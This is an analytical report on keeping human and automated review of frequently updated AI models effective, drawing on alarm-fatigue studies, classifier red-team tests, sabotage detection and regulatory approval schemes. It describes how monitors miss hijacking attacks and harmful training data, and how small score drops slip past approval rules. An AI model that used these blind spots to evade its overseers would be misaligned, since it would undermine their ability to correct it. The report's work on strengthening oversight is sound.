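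These results follow from the curve Turan assumed, as he acknowledges, and nobody has fitted that curve to real reviewers. The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different curve. Its simulated reviewer improves during a warm-up, then declines to an accuracy of between 50% and 70% in the paper's examples, and recovers overnight. The difference matters a lot. Under Turan's formula with a capacity of 25, about 52% of dangerous actions pass when the guard escalates everything, if those actions are spread evenly through the queue. (His 57% presumably reflects the order of the actions in his data.) Raising the minimum reliability from 20% to 70% cuts this to about 22%, and escalating everything could then be the safest policy.

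Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If reviewers miss that many, most of the dangerous actions get through at any escalation rate, so the choice of rate hardly matters. And two thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation are dangerous, so it can't show how reviewers perform when they almost never see a dangerous one.

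A simpler reason to doubt that more review of model updates would backfire is that reviewers can choose what to read first. Someone with 500 interactions to read can start with the most suspicious, while a person supervising a live agent has to take its actions as they come. In Turan's simulation, reviewing a harmless action does damage only when it comes before a dangerous one. If the reviewer took the actions with the highest risk scores first, any extra ones would come last and couldn't affect the earlier reviews. The reviewer would still catch 20% of the dangerous actions among the extra ones, so escalating everything would be safest even in that simulation. The extra reading still takes time, and a long day might affect the next day's work.

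More updates can also reduce scrutiny even when reviewers aren't tired. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who glance at an AI's draft, estimate the chance of an error, and decide whether a full check is worth the time. In a simple version of this decision, suppose an escaped error costs the company 100 times as much as a check, and a check catches half of all errors. The reviewer should then check any draft with more than a 2% chance of an error. If a backlog makes each check five times as expensive, the threshold rises to 10%, and drafts with a 5% chance of an error go unchecked. Each decision may be sensible given the long queue, but the company ends up with less review than it planned. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents do more than people can review, and warns that it can exist long before a failure reveals it.

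Overestimating reviewers' accuracy can also do harm. *READY or Not* (2026) examines how many of an AI agent's cases a company must send to people to reach a given level of reliability. The answer depends on how often those people are right, which the company has to assume. If they are right 70% of the time, sending them every case makes the system 70% reliable, however many reviewers there are. If the company assumes they are right more often, it can appear to meet its target while accepting more of the agent's work without review. The accepted work is then less reliable, and in some cases the system failed a test it had passed under the more cautious assumption.

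### Faults that a careful reader misses

Reviewers can miss a problem even when they have the evidence on the screen, plenty of time and few other items to read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible error. They missed them because they ran generic checks and didn't look for evidence that could have revealed the defects.

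Tests of this kind often report a score called AUROC, the chance that a reviewer rates a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) reports that the best AI auditor scored only 0.77 at detecting sabotage in 11 codebases from AI safety research, and that people with AI help did slightly worse.

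Training data may be harder to judge than code, because reviewers have to predict how the model will generalise from it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to predict whether training on a dataset would make another model more deceptive, more sycophantic or worse in another specific way. Each forecaster saw 100 examples from the dataset and a description of the model and the failure. The leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, so some did no better than guessing. Boredom or fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the forecasters were AI models. People might do better, but Chen and colleagues did not test them.

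Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that some harmful training data looks harmless to the automated monitors meant to catch it, and an attentive person could well miss it too.

Chen and colleagues did raise the forecasting score, to 0.80, by combining two kinds of information. An AI agent searched the whole dataset, typically sampling 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and rated how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often each type of failure had followed earlier training runs and how prone the AI model already was to it. A company with a five-hour update cycle would soon have a long record of earlier updates to learn from. But the method has been tried only on small datasets of example answers for a model to imitate. It may work less well on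 billions of tokens of live use, where the effect of an interaction also depends on the reward attached to it.

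## Which changes to the review process help?

Most trials of ways to reduce alarm fatigue took place in hospitals, and most of those measured the number of alarms. Few checked whether staff then caught more of the problems that mattered, so a large effect in these trials is often weaker evidence than it seems.

### Fewer and more relevant items

The obvious remedy for overload and habituation is to stop showing people things they don't need to see. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes an American intensive care unit that changed 17 settings on its heart monitors and retrained its nurses. Alarms fell from about 88 per patient per day to 59, and more than 90% of the drop came from types of alarm that the unit had switched off. But the 24 nurses surveyed both before and after the changes felt much the same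 about alarms, and half still wanted more training. The project did not measure whether nurses responded faster.

Removing useless alarms did change how people responded in a simulator. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) describes a test in which 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after mannequins. Half of them heard 18 alarms, and the other half heard the same sequence without seven alarms that needed no action. The group with fewer alarms dealt with 87% of them, compared with 69% in the other group, and handled 2.6% of those incorrectly instead of 9.5%. The drop in errors is encouraging. The higher response rate may mean little, because ten of the 18 alarms needed no action. Someone who dealt with all eight important alarms and ignored six of the others would have scored only 67%.

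Hospitals can also adjust alarm limits for each patient. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports a study in which adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing by 15% cut non-actionable alarms by 43%. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) reports a much smaller effect from software that prompts nurses to make such adjustments. The monitor suggested new limits after a nurse had silenced the same alarm five times in half an hour. The alarms it targeted fell by only 4.7%, and oxygen alarms did not fall. The unit had already relaxed some of its default settings, which may have left less room for improvement. Some of the study's authors worked for Philips, which makes the software.

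Short meetings about alarms had mixed results at a children's hospital. Staff in four units discussed the patients whose monitors sounded most often, and those patients then had far fewer alarms. Some of the drop may have been chance, since an unusually noisy day tends to be followed by a quieter one. The total number of alarms in the units barely changed, because staff discussed fewer than one patient per unit per day.

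A cheaper approach is to leave the alarms unchanged and remind nurses what to do. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) put a laminated checklist under each monitor in one unit for 15 days, and response times fell by 15–23%. But the researchers did not assign nurses at random, and senior nurses also gave occasional reminders. The checklist's novelty could also explain an improvement over two weeks. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 publications and concluded that it remains uncertain which approaches work best and whether the benefits last.

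The best evidence that relevance matters comes from nine Dutch intensive care units. In 2018 and 2019 they switched, in random order, to software that warned doctors only about drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. Patients then received 12% fewer of these combinations, after adjustment for other differences. This result is more useful than a count of alarms because it concerns what happened to patients. But only five of the nine units had used drug-combination alerts before, so some of the benefit may have come from adding relevant alerts rather than removing irrelevant ones.

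A company could similarly hide test results that never lead anyone to reject an update, but a warning that has been wrong 100 times may still be the only one that would reveal a rare fault. It would be safer to keep running the test and use software to check the results for a trend.

### One large decision instead of many small ones

Grouping requests also reduces habituation and makes harmful items less rare among the decisions a person faces. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an AI agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together, but they did not test this. Claude Code users do reject plans much more often than single commands, but plans may also deserve rejection more often.

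Reviewers should catch harmful model updates more often if they review a week's updates together. If 1% of updates are harmful and a company releases one every five hours, about 29% of weeks contain at least one harmful update (1 − 0.99³⁴). By the earlier formula, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who weighs both kinds of error equally should catch 71% of the bad weeks, compared with 10% of bad updates reviewed one at a time. The reviewer would probably find it harder to spot one bad change among 34, as code reviewers seem to when a change is long. But even if d′ fell to 1, the reviewer would catch 35% of the bad weeks. A slow drift, such as Composer's growing habit of asking questions, might be easier to see over a week.

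Rejecting a bad week of updates also discards about 33 harmless ones, unless the engineers can find the one at fault. At Cursor, a weekly decision would also either slow training or come after most of the updates were already live.

### Breaks, rotation and shorter sessions

Breaks help with tiredness and the decline in attention during a long watch. Mackworth's experiments showed decades ago that a half-hour break can restore detection. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a study of trainee radiologists whose performance fell over each workday and partly recovered after a midday break. The recovery was weaker towards the end of the week, so a short break may not make up for several long days.

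Tired reviewers may raise more false alarms instead of becoming more lenient. Mou and colleagues also cite a test with 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases correctly identified fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A company that looked only for falling rejection rates would miss this kind of decline.

Capping the number of cases makes sense for similar reasons, though the evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day instead of the usual 50 or so, but a single incident isn't enough to determine where the limit should be. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI help, but don't report how many more errors people catch as a result.

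Someone who approves a checkpoint every five hours already gets long breaks, so caps on workload would matter more for someone who spends eight hours reading 500 interactions. Unlike breaks, rotation can bring in a reviewer who doesn't know how the model behaved last month. None of these scheduling changes makes harmful updates less rare.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed and reduce the effect of one person's odd standards. If each catches half of the harmful updates and their misses are independent, together they catch 75%. If either can block an update, they also raise nearly twice as many false alarms as one reviewer would.

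The advantage of a second reviewer disappears easily. Suppose each reviewer relaxes a little because someone else will look too, and the share of problems each one catches drops from 50% to 30%. Together they then catch 51%, so it takes two people to catch about as much as one attentive reviewer would.

Hospital pharmacists sometimes act as second reviewers when a doctor overrides a drug alert. At the teaching hospital studied in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations. So about one review in 40 changed a prescription. That may well be worth a pharmacist's time when the drugs are dangerous. But the second reviewer also faces a long run of harmless cases, and could lose interest as the first one did.

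A company can make two reviewers less likely to rely on each other by hiding each one's verdict from the other. It could also give them different evidence, so that they are less likely to miss the same faults. For example, one could read sample answers while the other examines test results and the reward definition. A second reviewer seems worth the money for a major release, but doubling the staff for every five-hour update is harder to justify.

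### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept a machine's answer. In the simplest version, reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's. This is meant to counter automation bias and anchoring, the pull of whatever answer a person sees first. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research that found people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. They also cite early evidence that users may dislike designs that make them rely less on a machine, so reviewers will probably skip the step if they can.

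The method suits one part of model review well, because it would record the kind of vague unease that OpenAI's testers felt about the sycophantic update. If approvers had to talk to a new version and write down a provisional verdict before opening the test results, the company could at least see how often they changed their verdicts after seeing good results.

This change would take more time, perhaps half an hour per update if the approver has to try the model properly. It also wouldn't solve the problem that harmful updates are rare. An approver who has seen 200 harmless updates will expect the next one to be harmless too, and can write "approve" as easily before opening the test results as after.

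### Letting software choose what people see

Automated screening leaves people fewer items to review, and a larger share of those items is harmful. In a system tiered by risk, software lets routine items through, sends doubtful or high-stakes ones to a person, and blocks a few kinds outright. Anthropic describes a simple version that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built for coding agents. A small AI model approved the 90% of actions that were routine and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack.

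Suppose that 10 of 1,000 updates are harmful, and a filter picks out the 100 most suspicious, including eight of the harmful ones. This raises the share of harmful updates in the reviewer's queue from 1% to 8%. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally should catch 41% of those eight, or about three. The same reviewer would catch only about one by reading all 1,000. The real gain would be smaller, because the harmless updates in the queue would also look suspicious, making them harder to tell apart from the harmful ones.

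How the software defines risk matters a lot. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital that sorted alerts by severity, and 34% at the one that did not. Other differences between the hospitals could explain some of this gap. The software also may not have let doctors override the most severe warnings, which would explain the 100% rate.

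Severity labels don't guarantee attention. At the teaching hospital where pharmacists reviewed overrides, doctors overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts labelled "very severe". One pair of blood thinners caused half of the alerts. The software searched too wide a time window and didn't use patient data such as heart measurements. An interaction can be very dangerous in theory but very unlikely to hurt a given patient, so a useful top tier has to account for both severity and likelihood.

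Model updates don't come with severity labels, but a company could require human review of any update that follows a change to the reward definition, uses a new source of data or produces an unusual test result. Nobody seems to have tested how well such rules pick out harmful updates.

### When the filter keeps saying no

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, according to Anthropic. The classifier is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. To carry one out, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

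Returning control to a person after repeated blocks is sensible. The blocks suggest that either the agent is trying to do something it shouldn't or the classifier has misunderstood the task, and a person is often well placed to tell which. The prompts that follow should also be less routine than ordinary ones. The weakness is that the person making the final decision wants the stalled task to resume. Anthropic gives no figures for how well people judge prompts after a fallback.

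A similar rule might work better for model updates. If the evaluation suite rejected three checkpoints in a row, the company could stop all automatic releases until somebody explained the rejections. That person would be investigating a known problem, which is more engaging than approving a fourth checkpoint.

### Filters that allow for a tired expert

A filter can also take account of the person who receives its cases. In research on learning to defer, a model learns both to answer a question and to decide when to pass it to an expert. If *x* is the case, *y* the correct answer and *m* the expert's answer, the model should pass the case on when

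P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* = *k* | *x*)

where the maximum is over all possible answers *k*. In other words, the expert gets the case if they are at least as likely to be right as the machine's best guess. Most earlier methods treated the expert's accuracy as constant.

FALCON, a system developed by Zhang and colleagues, treats an expert's accuracy as dependent on how many cases the expert has already handled. Sending the expert a case now makes them more tired later, so FALCON is trained to take later cases into account and can save the expert's attention for harder ones. The operator sets a minimum and maximum for the share of cases that people handle. In tests on images of everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone and emotional scenes, FALCON was generally more accurate than four earlier methods at every level of human involvement. It also worked with fatigue patterns it had not been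 trained on, though these came from the same family of curves. The experts were all simulated, so the tests can't show that real reviewers tire in this way.

Mou and colleagues came closer to real behaviour by replaying the answers of three people who had each labelled 200 small photographs. Their system learns from the expert's record rather than assuming a particular fatigue curve. Compared with a method that ignored time, it raised the combined accuracy of person and machine by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. The test was a little too easy because the researchers had trained the system on accuracy curves built from the same people's answers.

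In a simulated version of the task, removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Most of the benefit came from knowing when in a session each person tends to do worse. A company might therefore get much of this benefit by scheduling reviews to avoid those times, unless a reviewer has an unusually bad day.

Reviewers can be limited by time as well as tiredness. DeCCaF is a related system for experts with limited capacity. If a team has time for 50 cases, the general principle is to send it the 50 in which human judgement is expected to prevent the most harm. These aren't always the cases in which the machine's confidence is lowest.

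These methods fit content moderation much better than model updates. They need many decisions and a fairly quick way to learn whether the expert was right, and a company that reviews checkpoints has neither. Mou and colleagues also warn that a system that rarely consults an expert can't detect when the expert has recovered.

### Too much trust and shared blind spots

One objection to automated screening is that people will trust the filter too much. They do seem to watch less. Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, and the Nuro engineer once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. However, an engineer at the software company Gusto still checks every action by hand when an agent works on live systems. His example comes from a vendor's collection of customer stories, which can't show how common his caution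 is.

Whether this trust is excessive depends on what people would have caught without the filter. Users who trusted Anthropic's classifier completely would still be much safer than the company's testers were without it. The objection is stronger where the filter is mediocre and the reviewers are good. If a test suite catches half of the harmful updates and a careful person would catch 80%, a company that relies on the suite alone catches 30 fewer out of every 100 harmful updates.

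The other objection is that an AI filter may share blind spots with the AI model it checks, especially if one company trained both on similar data. Outside tests partly address this. The safety company Apollo Research tried synthetic attacks on auto mode, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protected. When Apollo then used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

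If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one missed about 8% of them (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). The improvement therefore seems real, and it suggests that some misses came from a lack of information, which a company can fix more easily than a blind spot built into the model. But the tests did not compare the classifier with another developer's, so they can't show how many of the remaining misses it shares with Claude. The 7% figure is also not an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

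Another outside evaluation is weaker evidence, because its attacks almost never worked even without the classifier. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude agents in auto mode, and none succeeded. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against the same models.

Adding a person doesn't necessarily cover a filter's blind spots. Anthropic's testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Evidently, the commands that fooled the software tended to fool people too. Shared blind spots are probably a greater danger for model updates, since the engineers who design the rewards may also write the tests, and harmful training data can look harmless to automated monitors. A company that screens updates should therefore plant known faults and also have people examine a random sample of what the filter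 passes, because reviewers who see only what it flags won't learn what it misses.

### The remedies compared

No trial has compared all these remedies with one another, and none has tested them on model updates, so the ratings are rough judgements.

| Remedy | Main cause it addresses | Strength of evidence | Fit to model updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer and more relevant warnings | Overload, habituation | Moderate: one randomised trial found fewer risky prescriptions, while many other studies only counted alarms | Good, if software keeps watching the hidden results |
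| Reminders | Lapses in routine | Weak: one short study without random assignment | Poor |
| Grouping | Habituation, rarity | Weak: no direct trial | Fair: slow drift becomes easier to see, but approval comes late |
| Breaks and caps on session length | Tiredness, long watches | Moderate for breaks, weak for caps | Good for people who read samples for hours, poor for occasional approvals |
| Rotation | Tiredness, boredom | Weak: mainly proposals | Fair: newcomers may miss slow changes |
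| Second independent reviewer | One person's misses and inconsistency | Weak: the gain depends on real independence | Good for major releases, expensive for frequent ones |
| Own verdict first | Automation bias, anchoring | Moderate in other tasks | Good where the approver can try the model |
| Automated screening with risk tiers | Volume, rarity | Moderate: a large experiment and outside tests, published by the filter's developer | Good, with random checks of what passes |
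| Deferral that allows for tiredness | Tiredness | Weak: simulations and replayed answers | Poor: too few decisions, and feedback comes too late |

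## How much human review could survive daily or per-interaction updates?

People can examine each update properly if updates come once a month. A dedicated team could barely do this with daily updates. With an update every five hours, people can follow the general trend but can't judge most checkpoints individually. If a model changed after every interaction, even automated tests could not keep up.

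Five reviewers who can each read attentively for 120 hours a month would have 600 hours in total. They might have to spread those hours over one update, 30 updates, 144 updates or, for a model that learns from 100 million interactions a day, three billion updates.

| Update rate | Team's time per update | What people could still read | What only machines could test | What no one would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
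| Monthly | 600 hours | Hundreds of long sessions, the reward definition, every odd test result, trial users' reactions | Small shifts across millions of interactions | Very rare faults, and harms slower than the trial |
| Daily | 20 hours | A few dozen long sessions and the oddest test results | Most behaviour before release | Harms that take more than a day to appear |
| Every five hours | About 4 hours | A summary and about ten long sessions, or the trend over a week | Nearly everything about a single checkpoint | How users fare with one version before the next replaces it |
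| Per interaction | 0.7 milliseconds | Samples of stored notes, and an occasional snapshot of the weights | The size of each change, and simple filters on what the model learns from | The behaviour of almost every version |

The main advantage of monthly updates is that reviewers have time to investigate concerns. If a new version feels slightly off, as GPT-4o did to some of OpenAI's testers, reviewers can write a test for the problem, run it on the old and new versions, and wait for the results. With daily updates, they would often have to decide before they knew what was bothering them. They would also need to work weekends or let updates wait until Monday.

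A five-hour cycle also makes it hard to tell which update caused a problem. If a user complains on Friday about something that began on Tuesday, any of about 14 updates could be the cause. That is another reason to review a week's updates together.

If everyone shared one model and its weights were updated after every interaction, each version would exist for less than a millisecond, far too short a time to run an evaluation suite. The company could test a snapshot every few hours, but by the time the results arrived, users would have a different model. If each user had their own weights instead, there would be millions of models to test. Software could still limit how much one interaction changes the weights, or block updates from suspicious interactions.

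### Letting reviewers set the pace

The most direct way to preserve human approval is to release updates only as fast as people can review them. The company keeps collecting data but trains in batches, and the model stays frozen between releases. *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank* recommends this for AI in medical devices, with data from everyday use collected to train the next planned version.

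Cursor has a good reason to object to freezing the model for a week, since it wants each training step to use data from the model currently in use. Five-hour cycles give it about 34 steps a week, each based on the newest version's behaviour. With a week-long freeze, all the data describes a single version. Having 34 times as much data makes the estimate of how to adjust the weights nearly six times less noisy, because noise falls with the square root of the amount of data. This helps, because Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy and that progress takes large batches. But the estimate holds only near the current weights, so Cursor can't simply take one step 34 times as long. If it takes many steps from the same batch, the later ones rely on the behaviour of a version that the earlier ones have already changed. Cursor seems to have published no comparison showing how much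 this harms training.

Waiting also deprives users of improvements. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a diagnostic model that its developer kept retraining on a growing set of patients. With immediate approval of every update, the model detected 92% of cases on average over the whole period. Under the most cautious policy that still allowed updates, it detected about 83%, although both policies ended with a model that detected about 95%. The simulation favoured fast approval because the first model detected only 57% of cases and had a lot of room to improve. When a mature product improves by two or three percent at a time, as Composer did, users lose much less by waiting a month. They may lose more when an update fixes a serious fault, so a company that batches its updates needs a faster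 route for urgent repairs, or at least a way to restore an earlier checkpoint.

Batching updates may have fewer drawbacks as agents take on longer tasks. Composer used to receive feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect users to check on future agents only every few hours or less. The feedback will then arrive more slowly but be more informative, because users will judge finished work.

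Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and types of work. A company with 100 such versions, each updated monthly, would have to review 100 updates a month, nearly as many as for one model updated every five hours. A limit based on review capacity therefore has to count updates across all versions.

A company could also separate training from general release. Users who volunteered would get the fast-changing model, and everyone else would get a version that people had reviewed. The company would need many volunteers to collect training data quickly. If training needs all the data that Cursor now collects in five hours, a tenth of its users would take about two days to produce it. The volunteers would also bear most of the risk, and the model might learn habits that suit them better than other users.

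### Approving the procedure

People could approve the procedure that produces updates, rather than each update, and then audit samples of the results. The procedure would include the reward definition, the filters that decide which interactions count, the tests each checkpoint must pass, limits on how far the model's behaviour may move, and rules for when training must stop. For Composer, one limit might keep the share of replies containing an edit within a few percent of its level in the last version a person examined.

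This puts human judgement where people seem most willing to use it. A procedure is short, written partly in ordinary language, and rarely changed, much like the plans that Claude Code's users reject far more often than single commands. A review of Composer's procedure would also have covered the rules behind both of its known faults.

But a reviewer can read a rule without seeing how a model will exploit it. Composer's old rule of dropping examples with broken tool calls probably looked like ordinary data cleaning. Nobody seems to have measured how often people spot such loopholes in advance. A company could do so by planting known ones, such as Composer's, in draft procedures and counting how many its reviewers catch. That would be much cheaper than training a faulty model to test them with.

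#### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves plans for changing medical AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency reviews the plan once, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without a new application for each. The plan must describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks, individually and together.

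FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, describes an example imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan allows retraining to make it faster if its accuracy stays above set levels. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight to users. If the manufacturer wants to change the dose of the imaging drug, it has to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover that.

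FDA officials confirmed in the webinar that the guidance also applies to devices that keep learning automatically. They advised manufacturers to discuss plans for these devices with the agency early, set clear boundaries for automatic updates, and propose a limited number of specific changes that they can test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

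Few medical devices seem to use this freedom to learn continuously. More than 1,500 AI devices had FDA clearance or authorisation by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, but devices on the market generally stay locked between controlled updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one update made under a plan, to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original, on patients whose data wasn't used in training. The process was careful, but it covered a single update and doesn't show that a plan can safely govern 144 updates a month.

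The FDA's approach also depends on defining a good result. Fibresolve performs one task, and doctors can eventually establish whether it was right. A coding agent or chatbot does thousands of different things, many of which have no single correct answer. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when applying, and that foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative AI. A company that trains a model on user behaviour can foresee that it will retrain the model but may have no idea what the model will learn.

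#### European law

The EU's AI Act makes a similar exception. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system must normally put it through a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the company determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. So one approval can, in principle, cover a long series of updates.

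The Act does not specify how detailed the description of these changes must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A company might write, for example, that it will retrain its model on user feedback as long as no test score falls by more than one point. This would permit almost any change in behaviour that the tests don't measure, and would let scores keep falling by small amounts over many updates. Regulators may well reject something so loose, but the rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is little regulatory practice to go by.

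#### Review that relaxes in stages

A procedure could also tightly limit what the AI can do and relax human review in stages. Suppose a company used AI to prescribe acne treatments, and the AI could choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians would review the decisions afterwards, and then they would check a weekly sample.

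The early stages would be short enough that boredom might not be a serious problem, and they would provide some useful evidence. By the rule of three, 500 prescriptions without a mistake would suggest an error rate below 0.6%, if the physicians noticed every mistake. The short list would probably improve safety as much as the review would, because it would limit the harm from mistakes nobody caught.

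This evidence only helps if the model stays the same. If it learned from each patient, the first 500 prescriptions would come from a series of earlier models, and reviewers would have to rely on the weekly sample to detect any decline since then. The company could restart the count after every update. A model updated monthly might then complete all the stages each time, but one updated every five hours would never leave the first stage unless it treated more than 100 patients in that time. Staged review therefore works best when updates are batched, so that each version can complete the stages before the next one replaces it.

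#### Rules for when to trust a model

Some experimental evidence suggests that ordinary people can write useful rules for an AI system in advance. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) recruited 240 crowd workers to study software that flags toxic comments. Of these, 180 searched for comments containing a particular word, looked at how the model had labelled them, and chose words for which they thought its labels were reliable. The system then acted on the model's label only if a comment contained one of those words. The other 60 wrote rules that flagged every comment containing a chosen word, without using the model.

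The workers spent only about ten minutes on the task, and most knew little about AI. Still, their rules raised the model's precision, the share of flagged comments that were toxic. On comments similar to the training data, the model with the rules did better than both the model alone and the simple word lists. On Reddit comments, which differed from the training data, the rules still improved the model, but the combination did not beat the word lists.

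That second result raises a concern for continually learning models, whose users and tasks keep changing. A rule about where to trust a model is based on the version that somebody examined, and further training might make the model less reliable on exactly the comments the rule leaves to it. Lai and colleagues did not test what happens after the model changes, so a company would have to recheck its rules against new versions.

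They also found that people wrote rules faster when they saw a list of the words the model relied on most. But their rules then overlapped much more with the list, which suggests that some of them were adopting the model's judgement when they were supposed to be checking it. People who approve a training procedure could do the same if an AI model drafts the tests and limits for them.

### Fifty small drops

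Once people approve only the procedure, automated tests are the only check on individual updates, and they can miss a slow decline. Suppose a model scores 80 points on an evaluation suite, and the procedure rejects any update that scores at least one point below the previous one. If 50 updates in a row each lower the score by 0.2 points, they all pass, and the model ends up at 70. With an update every five hours, this would take about ten days.

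Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a series of successful trials can lead to a drug much worse than the first. Feng and colleagues tested whether the same could happen to medical AI. They simulated a developer whose updates alternately made the model worse at detecting a disease and worse at ruling it out. Each update lost 2.5 percentage points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to five points on one measure if the other improved.

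| What the test compared each update with | Average number of updates approved | Detected cases at the end | Healthy people correctly cleared at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0 | 79% | 79% |
| The last approved version | 8.9 | 72% | 72% |
| The original version | 1.2 | 78% | 78% |
| Every approved version, with stricter control of errors | 1.0 | 78% | 78% |

When the test compared each update only with its predecessor, the model became about seven points worse on both measures, even though every approval required an apparent improvement on one of them. Feng and colleagues designed the simulation to produce this problem, so it doesn't show how often real updates cause it. But training on imperfect rewards could easily push a model in the same direction many times in a row, as happened when Composer learned to ask too many questions.

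The company could compare every update with a fixed earlier checkpoint as well as with the last one. In the example with 50 drops, the fifth update would be a full point below the original and would fail the test after 25 hours. Larger drops are also much easier to detect. Suppose the suite consists of pass-or-fail tasks, the model passes about 80% of them, and each version gets different tasks. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant drop, the company would need about 630,000 tasks per version if the true drop were 0.2 points, but only about 300 if it were ten points. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce both numbers, but the first would still be far larger.

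Regulators use fixed comparisons too. The FDA wants a change control plan to compare each modified version with the device as it was before any changes, and to consider the combined effect of the changes. In China, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a manufacturer has to apply for review if retraining on new data makes a device perform significantly differently from the last registered version. Small changes should therefore trigger a review once they add up, though a manufacturer that tests on too few patients might find no significant difference even after a large drop in performance.

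### What a fixed comparison misses

An old checkpoint can become too easy to beat. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the updates improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The original model was right only about 70% of the time. A test that compared updates only with this model approved about 42 of them and ended with one that was right 75% of the time. Tests that compared updates with the latest approved version ended with one that was right 80% of the time. The company could have lost most of its progress without ever failing the comparison with the original. It therefore needs to compare updates with at least a fixed checkpoint and the best version so far.

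Somebody also has to decide when to replace the fixed checkpoint, and replacing it can bring the drift back, though more slowly. If a person approves a new reference version every month, and each can score just under one point below the last, the model could still lose ten points in less than a year. That is far better than losing them in ten days, and the person has about ten chances to notice. They would be more likely to notice if they kept several old checkpoints and looked at the whole history of scores each time.

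A fixed comparison also works only for what the company measures. A model can become more flattering while its coding score stays the same, or get worse for a small group of users while the average improves. Fibresolve's update had to meet the original targets for overall accuracy, but its developers compared accuracy within patient subgroups to that of the previous version. This is fine for one update, but over many updates, a subgroup's accuracy could slip a little each time while overall accuracy still met the target.

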